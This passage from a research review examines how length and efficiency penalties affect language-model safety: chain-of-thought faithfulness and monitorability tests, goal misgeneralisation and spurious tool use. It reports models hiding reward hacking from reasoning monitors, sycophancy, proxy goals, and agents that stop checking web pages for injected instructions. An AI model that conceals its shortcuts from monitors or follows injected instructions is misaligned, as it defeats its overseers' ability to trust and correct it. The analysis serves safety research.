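The comparison also does not isolate the effect of length pressure, because the original models had not received the same training without a length target. The earlier test with fraud and deception prompts did include such a control, and the penalty barely changed how often those models complied. Some of the safety loss under L1 may therefore come from further training on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewarded both safe behaviour and brevity. Safe responses fell to 65.0%, and the other measures stayed within a point of the original. The method shortened the chain of thought by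 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks.

The evidence suggests that brevity removes errors when the model already tends to reach the right answer and would use extra text to reopen settled questions or pursue irrelevant material, but that it also removes safeguards if the extra work matters only in cases that are missing from training or that the checker cannot recognise.

Rare dangers are the hardest case, because a safeguard adds work to every task but helps on very few. Suppose that checking web pages for hidden instructions lengthens an agent's reasoning enough to reduce its reward by 2%, and that without the check it fails whenever a page contains an attack. The agent earns 0.98 per task with the check and, on average, 1 minus the share of tasks that contain an attack without it. Training therefore favours the check only if attacks appear in more than 2% of training tasks. If they never appear,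 any length penalty favours dropping the check, however much damage an attack might do later.

A developer could correct this by including attacks in training far more often than they occur in use, or by not penalising the tokens spent on the check. If an agent has already stopped checking, warning it that a page may be hostile would help show what changed. If it resumes the check, it has probably lost only the habit. If it still follows the hidden instructions, it may have lost the skill, or it may no longer pursue what its user asked for. The experimenter could test the skill separately by asking the agent to find the hidden instructions on the page.

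## Does shortened reasoning still show what the model is acting on?

Researchers can test for a changed goal by putting a model in situations where different goals lead to different actions, but those situations take a lot of work to build. Reading the chain of thought is quicker. If a coding agent writes that only the visible tests matter, its developers know what to investigate. This helps only if the model acts on the reasons it writes down, and a length penalty might cut the sentences that reveal the model's real reasons. In the refactoring tests, an AI judge could not tell from the compressed model's reasoning that it would leave out code. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties as one reason to expect chains of thought to become less useful for oversight.

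Faithfulness is how well a chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the chain of thought to detect a given influence on the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can have one property without the other. For example, a reader might learn from it that a user's opinion influenced the answer, but find the other reasons too vague to predict the model's next answer.

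### Admitting to a hint

In the hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. Anthropic's hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system.

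How often a model admits to using a hint depends heavily on how researchers run the test. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which reports Anthropic's 2025 results, found that DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it used one. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* put R1's rate at 59% for the professor hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which compared twelve open models, put R1's rate at 74.8%. All three figures are for R1, so the gaps presumably come mostly from differences in the hints, the questions and what counts as an admission. A single rate is therefore not very informative, and rates for different models are comparable only if they come from the same test.

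Even then, training can change how often a model's reasoning mentions the hints it used without changing its general tendency to disclose what influenced its answers. Anthropic's researchers found that models mentioned these hints less often on harder questions, with a relative drop of 32% for R1 and 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If training changes the questions on which hints change the model's answer, the rate may move for that reason alone. A model that answers inconsistently will also sometimes pick the hinted option by chance, and the test will then count its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

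In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to an argument that it writes out in full and relies on.

### Predicting the next answer

The simulatability test avoids hints. It checks whether the chain of thought helps an observer predict what the model will do with a related question. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, uses this test to measure faithfulness. Other language models act as the observers. They see a question and the model's answer, then predict its answer to a similar question, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The score is:

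faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Qwen3-8B, observers correctly predicted 68.3% of answers without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning therefore closed 9.5 points of the 31.7-point gap to perfect accuracy, for a score of about 30%.

This is closer to a test of goals than the hint test is, because a goal should also predict behaviour in new cases. But the related questions came from the same datasets as the originals, so a model could score well on them and still act on different reasons in an unfamiliar setting.

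### Opposite results from the same models

Arora and Zanette found in a hint test that their length penalty reduced faithfulness. The original model scored 0.622, and the models they trained to be brief scored between 0.480 and 0.583. A model without reasoning training scored 0.301, so the brief models kept between 56% and 88% of the original model's advantage over that baseline.

The two researchers who ran the spelling and refactoring tests also tested the same trained models, and found that faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. The results differed mainly because the researchers defined faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette's software searched the chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted as faithful. The two researchers had an AI judge decide whether the model wrote that its answer depended on the hint. If a model wrote that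 the professor favoured C but that it should work the answer out for itself, and then answered C, it was faithful by the first definition and unfaithful by the second.

A model can get worse at mentioning hints while getting better at admitting that it relies on them. In a made-up example, a hint changes 100 of a model's answers. Before training, the model mentions the hint in 62 of them but says it will ignore the hint in 42 of those, so it admits relying on it in only 20. After training, it mentions the hint in 52 and says it will ignore it in 17 of those, which leaves 35 admissions.

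Mention rates also differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. When the two researchers counted mentions, they reproduced Arora and Zanette's scores within the margin of error for all but one model, but only after trying the hint in several places. In their other tests, they put it in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers, and they concluded that this placement explained most of the remaining difference between the two sets of mention scores.

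The stricter definition seems better for finding out what a model acts on. If a model writes that it will ignore the professor and then follows the professor, its account is misleading, which is what the test is supposed to catch. A mention is still useful to a monitor because it points to an influence to investigate. Arora and Zanette's result is therefore evidence that models with shorter reasoning reveal fewer such influences, but weak evidence that these models misstate their reasons more often.

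The rise in admissions also appeared in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which the two researchers trained themselves. It was roughly proportional to how much the training had shortened the models' answers to maths problems. Short answers could already have been more faithful, with training only making them more common. To test this, the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B's admission rate at each length to calculate what its overall rate would be if its answers were as short as the trained model's. In the most strongly penalised version, the change in length left about 59% of the rise unexplained. At the same length, the trained model was more likely than the original to admit relying on the hint.

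The researchers also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, using both a positive and a negative wording to cancel out any tendency to say yes. When the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, models trained with a length penalty were more likely to report using it. This remained true when the trained model answered questions about the original model's chain of thought instead of its own. The researchers could not explain why.

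The text that a penalty removes may matter less to the answer than the text it leaves. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment that corrupted individual steps of models' reasoning and found that this had no effect on the answer once the model was 70–85% of the way through its reasoning. If a penalty mostly removes what a model writes after it has settled on an answer, the remaining text could be a better guide to the decision. This can't fully explain the rise in admissions, since the rise persisted among answers of equal length.

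### Three penalties on three models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the hard cutoff, Kimi's group-relative reward and L1's exact target. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each method on about 2,200 competition maths problems, which produced nine models. They tested the L1 models with requested lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which brought the total to fifteen settings.

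The simulatability test used seven datasets. In six, the model predicted something about a person from a short description, such as whether an employee would leave or a patient had heart disease. In the seventh, it chose which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Each cell below gives the faithfulness score followed by the model's consistency, which is the share of ten repeated answers that match its most common one.

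| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.8% / 90.9% | 32.7% / 89.1% | 38.4% / 91.9% |
| Hard cutoff | 29.6% / 91.3% | 29.0% / 87.9% | 38.5% / 91.5% |
| Group-relative reward | 33.1% / 90.9% | 23.0% / 84.9% | 29.7% / 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% / 89.4% | 24.6% / 88.0% | 21.5% / 84.7% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% / 89.3% | 24.3% / 87.1% | 21.3% / 84.4% |
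| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% / 87.8% | 26.4% / 86.2% | 20.3% / 83.2% |

Faithfulness was significantly lower than in the original model in eleven of the fifteen settings. Three of the four exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where the group-relative reward cut reasoning to around 350 tokens but raised the faithfulness score. The fourth was the hard cutoff on Olmo3-7B, which shortened reasoning by 29% without significantly reducing faithfulness.

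Length explains these results poorly. In two of the three models, L1 gave its lowest score at the longest requested length. Across the fifteen settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

A model's consistency limits how well anyone can predict its answers. If a model answers yes to a question in six attempts out of ten, even a perfect account of its reasons can't raise an observer's accuracy above 60%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated this upper limit as the score of an ideal observer that always guesses the model's most common answer. For Olmo3-7B, it fell from 73.0% to 47.1% under L1 at 3,000 tokens. In eight of the eleven settings where faithfulness dropped, the fall in the upper limit accounted for more than half of the drop.

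The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same problems without length pressure, so some of the inconsistency may come from reinforcement learning on maths. Some may also come from damage to the model's abilities. L1 lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 92% to between 67% and 71%, and the largest losses of faithfulness were in that model. The group-relative reward on Qwen3-4B is better evidence that length pressure reduces faithfulness, because faithfulness dropped by almost ten points while accuracy on MATH500 barely changed (89% before, 90% after).

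The effect also varied a lot between tasks. On a task of predicting whether a bank's customers would accept an offer, Qwen3-4B became more consistent under L1, and its faithfulness rose by around 20 points. On a breast cancer task, Qwen3-8B improved by 10 to 19 points. The largest losses were on a diabetes task.

### The diabetes patients

In the diabetes task, the model reads a patient's measurements and predicts whether the patient has the disease. The original Olmo3-7B relied almost entirely on glucose. It answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor. Observers who read this reasoning could predict its other answers well, and its faithfulness score was 76.7%.

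After L1 training, with a requested length of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, in about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and in a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell to 11.8%. For patients with prediabetic glucose, the model's chain of thought still presented glucose as the main risk factor. Glucose probably still influenced the model's answers most, but it no longer determined them reliably.

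The model often gave the same patient different answers, so at least part of the change was noise rather than a concealed new aim. A model that had secretly switched to another rule, such as judging by age, would give the same patient the same answer each time, but its stated reasons would no longer predict those answers. The model may also have given more weight to other risk factors, which would explain some of the extra yes answers. An experimenter could test this by changing one measurement at a time and averaging many answers for each version of the patient.

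Inconsistency does not explain all of the lost faithfulness. The chains of thought were least informative where the model answered two related questions differently, and these cases best show what it acts on. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second, yet its reasoning about the first dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose. All three observers predicted the second answer wrongly when they read that reasoning and correctly when they did not.

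In such cases, the original models' reasoning lowered observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In ten of the fifteen settings, efficiency training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points. So the original reasoning already left out or got wrong some of what influenced the models' answers, and efficiency training often made this worse.

### Spotting an outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability by prompting a model with cues that might sway its answer. In one set of tasks, the model helped a user make a decision and could see evidence of the user's preferences, for example in a profile or browsing history. The risk here is sycophancy, or adjusting an answer to match what the user wants to hear. The other set had 150 medical exam questions with an added claim that most colleagues chose a particular wrong option or that doctors diagnosed it most often. Another AI model then read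 only the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

Their measure, which comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, allows for chance. Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 50% of attempts with the cue and 20% without it. The cue then explains at least 30 of every 50 cued answers, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of the cued answers, its detection rate is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The measure multiplies this by a term for false alarms:

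monitorability = detection rate × √(share correctly cleared without the cue × share correctly cleared with it)

If the monitor correctly clears 95% of the answers given without the cue and 90% of those where the model saw the cue but did not give the cued answer, monitorability is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.69.

Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest ones began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. This takes only a sentence or two, which may be why it remained in the shortened reasoning.

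The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less in most trained models, but by more than 0.2 in all three models trained with L1 at 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the chain of thought had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% in the original model. In Qwen3-4B, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned the cue only as support for a conclusion apparently reached on medical grounds rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor was instructed not to count these mentions as admissions.

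The drop in monitorability depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. Under L1 at 512 tokens, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did under the hard cutoff, but its monitorability was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore can't set one safe length for every model.

These scores also depend on the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes tests meant to assess both how easy a model is to monitor and how much a more capable monitor can extract from the same reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a single monitor, and a better one might have recovered some of the loss.

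How much a cue sways the model is a separate question from whether the cue is visible. Efficiency training did not make any of the models noticeably more sycophantic, but it made some of them more susceptible to the medical cues. In Olmo3-7B, adding the "most frequent diagnosis" cue raised the chance of the cued answer by 25 percentage points before training with the group-relative reward and by 39 points afterward. Qwen3-8B's susceptibility rose by at most 6 points. The Olmo3-7B result fits the shortcut hypothesis, because deferring to what is common takes less work than reasoning through the case, but it is only suggestive without a control trained with no length pressure.

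Earlier experiments on length penalties and monitorability had conflicting results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect, and a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a penalty above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' own results could explain the difference if the reasoning was compressed more heavily in the toy tasks.

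All the models in the faithfulness experiments learned brevity from maths problems, which contained no planted hints or user opinions. Training therefore never penalised them for admitting an influence, and the experiments measure only how a habit learned on maths carries over to other tasks. The result could be worse if the training tasks offered shortcuts. The experiments also do not cover agents. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark that gives agents hidden tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough.

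### Penalising length and penalising content

A length penalty applies equally to every sentence, whereas a content penalty depends on what the model says. In a 2025 study cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Baker and colleagues penalised reward hacking in the chain of thought, and the models hid their intent but kept hacking. Google described an accidental content penalty in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

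A length penalty can create much less incentive to leave out a disclosure than a penalty on the disclosure itself. Suppose two rollouts take the same shortcut and earn the same reward for a correct answer, but only one includes a 20-token sentence disclosing the shortcut. A content penalty of 0.5 on that sentence makes the other rollout's reward 0.5 higher. Under Arora and Zanette's length penalty at α = 0.4, if the rollouts average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, leaving out the sentence raises the reward by only about 0.004.

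That gain grows as the reasoning gets shorter. If rollouts average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, leaving out the same sentence gains about 0.04, ten times as much. This might help explain why monitorability held up under moderate compression and fell under heavy compression, although the models in those experiments had no shortcuts to admit during training. In a training environment with a flawed checker, the effect would be more direct, because some of the penalised tokens would be admissions.

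A developer who trains for brevity in such an environment could track how often the model takes shortcuts, as measured by a program that doesn't read the reasoning, and what share of those shortcuts appears in its reasoning. If the model is improving, the shortcut rate should fall without the share falling too. If only the share falls, the model is taking as many shortcuts as before and its reasoning has become a worse guide to them.

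## Do networks prefer simple proxies to the intended goal?

Models can learn proxies without any efficiency pressure, because training favours some patterns over others even when developers don't intend it to. The best-known example is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complex ones. If a proxy is usually simpler than the intended goal, this bias alone could explain why systems pursue proxies. Efficiency pressure would contribute only if it made the bias stronger.

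### Short rules and fast rules

A rule is simple if it has a short description, and efficient if it takes little computation to apply. To test whether a number is prime, you could divide it by every smaller number except 1. This rule fits on one line, but confirming a 20-digit prime with it takes more than a billion billion divisions. A table of all 78,498 primes below a million is very long, but it gives an almost immediate answer for any number it covers. A penalty on computation favours the table, while a penalty on size favours the one-line rule.

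Theorists sometimes combine program length and running time in one measure. One example is Levin complexity, which *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses to explain a related measure. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and takes the lowest total among the programs that produce a given output. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit. A 200-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 220, and a 300-bit program that runs for a thousand steps scores about 310, so the measure penalises slowness far less than length. A customer who pays by the token has more reason to care about running time, because a thousand times as many tokens cost a thousand times as much.

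Simplicity bias is not itself a form of efficiency pressure. An ordinary image network performs the same number of operations on every image, so it saves no computation by relying on colour instead of shape. If it relies on colour, it does so because it learns to use colour more easily than shape under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

A developer who penalised a network's depth might favour simple features by accident. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) starts from earlier findings that a network's first layers tend to learn easy features and its later layers harder ones. Fel (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, found that simple features such as colour were readable throughout an image network. These experiments did not include a depth penalty.

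### One easy feature and many hard ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong the bias can be. In one of their datasets, each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers fell into one of five ranges that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example correctly.

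To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex ones made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the training data. Even with 249 complex features and one simple feature, a larger network still used only the simple one.

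The same thing happened with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. This is less surprising, since the digit was probably also the more reliable feature. One of the networks reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. The networks still ignored the complex features and got about 5% of new examples wrong. But they got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning a complex one.

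A network can represent a feature without using it in its predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the digits and photographs and found that networks represent information about the photographs internally. If this also happens in agents, a system could represent the outcome its developer wanted and still act on a proxy.

### How much data it takes to abandon a proxy

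Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias as a trade-off between two costs:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained

Suppose the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5, and the digit's colour usually indicates the answer. With invented numbers, say a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per image unexplained, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. With 5,000 training images, both rules total 2,600 bits. The colour rule has the smaller total when there are fewer images, and the shape rule does when there are more.

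Marty and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind with different amounts of data. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the answer very well, but a network could use them only by memorising many different patterns. The networks relied on shape with an intermediate amount of data and on watermarks with a lot. Simplicity bias kept them from using the complicated proxy until they had enough data to learn it. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations.

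The prediction is impressive, but "simple" has a particular meaning here. Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length from how much data a network needed to learn it when no other feature was informative. A simple rule is therefore one the network learns from little data, which may not be the rule with the shortest description in words or code.

Their account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on an unreliable feature. If the only alternative is guessing, which leaves 1 bit per example unexplained, a complex rule of L bits is worth learning after about L examples. With the unreliable feature, the networks had to guess on only a tenth of the examples, so replacing it would take about ten times as much data. The networks could have had enough data to learn the complex features when no simpler one was available, but too little to replace the unreliable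 feature.

Whether simplicity bias does harm depends on which feature is easier to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, which has a strong simplicity bias, with Muon, a training algorithm that learns features more evenly. The comparison used images containing a digit and a misleading pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly found that different tests of robustness favour different amounts of simplicity bias.

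### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature doesn't necessarily have a wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a similar problem in agents. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome.

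The agent sometimes got the coin anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The agent therefore probably collected most of these coins by accident while moving right.

The agent may have learned only a heuristic, to keep going right, rather than the goal of reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was not steering towards the place where the coin used to be.

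Another of their games gives better evidence of a goal, because the agent steered towards the same outcome in mazes it had never seen. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When new mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

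In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this more systematically. They trained over 100 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects and scored each object by how often an agent chose it. The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never had to compare in training.

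Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. But colour had more influence in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So even for features as basic as colour and shape, it is hard to predict which one an agent's goal will follow.

### Simplicity or missing variety?

While the coin was always at the end of the level, running to the end earned the same reward as fetching the coin. This lack of variety made the failure possible, because the agent couldn't learn from the reward which of the two its designers wanted. But it doesn't explain why the agent learned to run right, since fetching the coin would have worked equally well. If nothing favoured either behaviour, we would expect some training runs to produce agents that went for the coin. Langosco and colleagues got the same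 behaviour from several random starting points, so something about the network or the algorithm must have favoured the proxy.

Networks may prefer proxies because proxies are simpler or, as Langosco and colleagues suggest, because they give an agent more frequent feedback than the intended goal does. In the game with keys and chests, for example, an agent comes across useful keys more often than it opens chests. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

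More varied training levels reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Including a few training levels where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of such levels. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Under ordinary training, it still headed for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. A version of the keys-and-chests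 game also required about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that an agent can follow a proxy and still be close to optimal if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal are rare enough. If those levels make up 1% of training, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the available reward, and further training may not recover it. The proof holds even if the proxy is no simpler than the goal. But rarity alone doesn't explain why agents needed ten times as much variety in one game as in another. The difference might arise because one game's proxy is easier to learn, since Marty and colleagues' formula also predicts that a network needs more data to abandon an easier proxy. However, the games differ in other ways too.

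One remedy is to search for the revealing levels automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that train mainly on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When 1% of the available levels had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods trained the mouse to find it. They worked less well in the keys-and-chests game when they estimated the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, because the agent rarely did well enough to show what that score was.

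### Cues that trigger the wrong tool

Language models can pick up similar proxies when they learn to use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where Python helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer. When they then added the web-index label to school arithmetic problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label.

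Another cue was an instruction about how to format the final answer. Yang and colleagues varied how reliably this cue appeared with factual questions in training, then measured how many percentage points it added to the search rate on maths questions.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
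| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished below 80%. A model trained without any cue showed differences of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the small values in the last two rows are probably noise. However, each row comes from a single 30-step training run, and the threshold might be different for other cues or longer training.

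The model formed the association only for search, the tool it had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths barely changed. When the researchers put code-related cues on the maths problems instead, the model did not learn a strong tendency to use Python unnecessarily on factual questions. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on factual questions added at most 3.5 percentage points to the search rate on maths.

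*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports something similar in models that learned to rate image quality through reinforcement learning. When a written description of the image's source had correlated with quality in training, reversing the descriptions lowered the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones from 0.881 to −0.027. Reversing an arbitrary A/B label lowered it much less. An A/B label is about as simple as a cue can be, so simplicity alone doesn't determine which proxies these models learn. The meaning a cue already has for the model seems to matter more.

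When Yang and colleagues' model followed the formatting cue, it made unnecessary searches, and in some cases its answers got worse. Its accuracy on school arithmetic was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it. Yang and colleagues call the habit a shortcut in a broader sense, because the model relied on a surface cue instead of what the task required. The habit developed without any penalty on tool use.

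In one case, efficiency pressure aimed at wasted tool calls weakened a proxy. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that an AI judge considered unnecessary. The search rate on cued maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on maths held up.

It is not obvious why this worked. The cue never appeared on a maths problem during training, so the judge could not penalise searches that the cue wrongly triggered there. It could penalise the occasional search on a maths problem without the cue, which could have taught the model either not to search on maths problems or not to search without the cue. The model apparently learned not to search on maths problems. But the published results for this penalty cover only maths problems, and they would look the same if the model had stopped searching altogether.

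### Does an added penalty strengthen the bias?

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) provides the most direct measurement, by varying a penalty on the size of a model's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs. In linear regression with enough data, a model with no penalty hardly relied on a misleading feature. As the penalty increased, its reliance rose to a peak and then fell. A weaker penalty favours features that vary strongly and consistently, such as a plain blue background, because small weights on them are enough to change the prediction. A very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs towards zero, including the part that depends on the misleading feature.

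Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in the range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the misleading feature. A developer who chooses the penalty by ordinary test scores will therefore get a model that relies on that feature to some extent. But they also found that a two-layer neural network relied on the feature even with almost no penalty, which means that much of the bias did not come from the penalty. Shah and colleagues' networks used only the simple feature with or without a weight penalty, so the penalty could hardly have increased their bias.

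A weight penalty makes parameters smaller but doesn't reduce their number, and multiplying by a small number takes as long as multiplying by a large one, so the penalty saves no computation. Yet this is the only kind of penalty for which a link between added pressure and simplicity bias has been measured. For penalties on tokens, steps or running time, the link is still an assumption. If anything, the evidence from reasoning length suggests the opposite. In an experiment that involved no training, Gema and colleagues found that models relied more on weak predictors of students' grades when they reasoned for longer.

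An obvious form of efficiency pressure on agents is a penalty for each step. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 for every step before they reached the object, but the penalty was the same for all of them, so the experiment can't show what effect it had. A rough calculation suggests that a step penalty could favour the intended goal, but only in the rare mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, an agent heading for either one takes the same route, so the penalty favours neither goal.

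Suppose the time limit is 200 steps, as in Brown and Young's mazes. One agent finds the cheese in 20 steps, while another waits in the corner until time runs out. Their rewards are 1 and 0 without a step penalty, and −0.9 and −20 with a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the agents differ this way in 1% of training mazes, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by 0.01 without the penalty and by about 0.19 with it. The penalty makes these rare mazes matter more, at least before the algorithm rescales the rewards.

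A charge for information could have the opposite effect. The agent has to look for the cheese, but it can reach the corner without looking because the corner is always in the same place. An agent charged for each observation may therefore get more reward by not looking, like the robot that restocked shelves by the clock. Researchers could test both predictions by varying each charge separately and measuring how many revealing mazes the agent needs before it learns to find the cheese.

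The timing of a penalty may also matter. Brown and Young found that when agents learned to pursue one object and then another, they continued to value features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Developers often add a length penalty to a model that has already learned to reason, as Arora and Zanette did. If language models behave like these agents, a proxy learned before the penalty could persist after it. Researchers who compare models only after efficiency training could then wrongly attribute the proxy to the penalty.

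## Would a cost on computation favour heuristics over explicit or hidden goals?

Hardly any experiments vary the penalty on computation and test whether a system's goals change, so the case for such an effect rests mostly on theory. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a system that searches for good actions instead of following rules of thumb. Such a system compares possible outputs or plans, much as a chess program compares moves, and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. An object can serve a purpose without this kind of search, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle.

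This definition concerns a system's internal workings, whereas a goal in the sense used here is a pattern in its behaviour. A system could have a goal without meeting the definition, since a large enough collection of heuristics could steer towards one outcome in many situations. A planner, meaning a system that searches, is more likely to keep steering towards the same outcome in unfamiliar situations, because it works out each action from its objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives but acknowledge that this assumption needs further study.

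### A table against a planner

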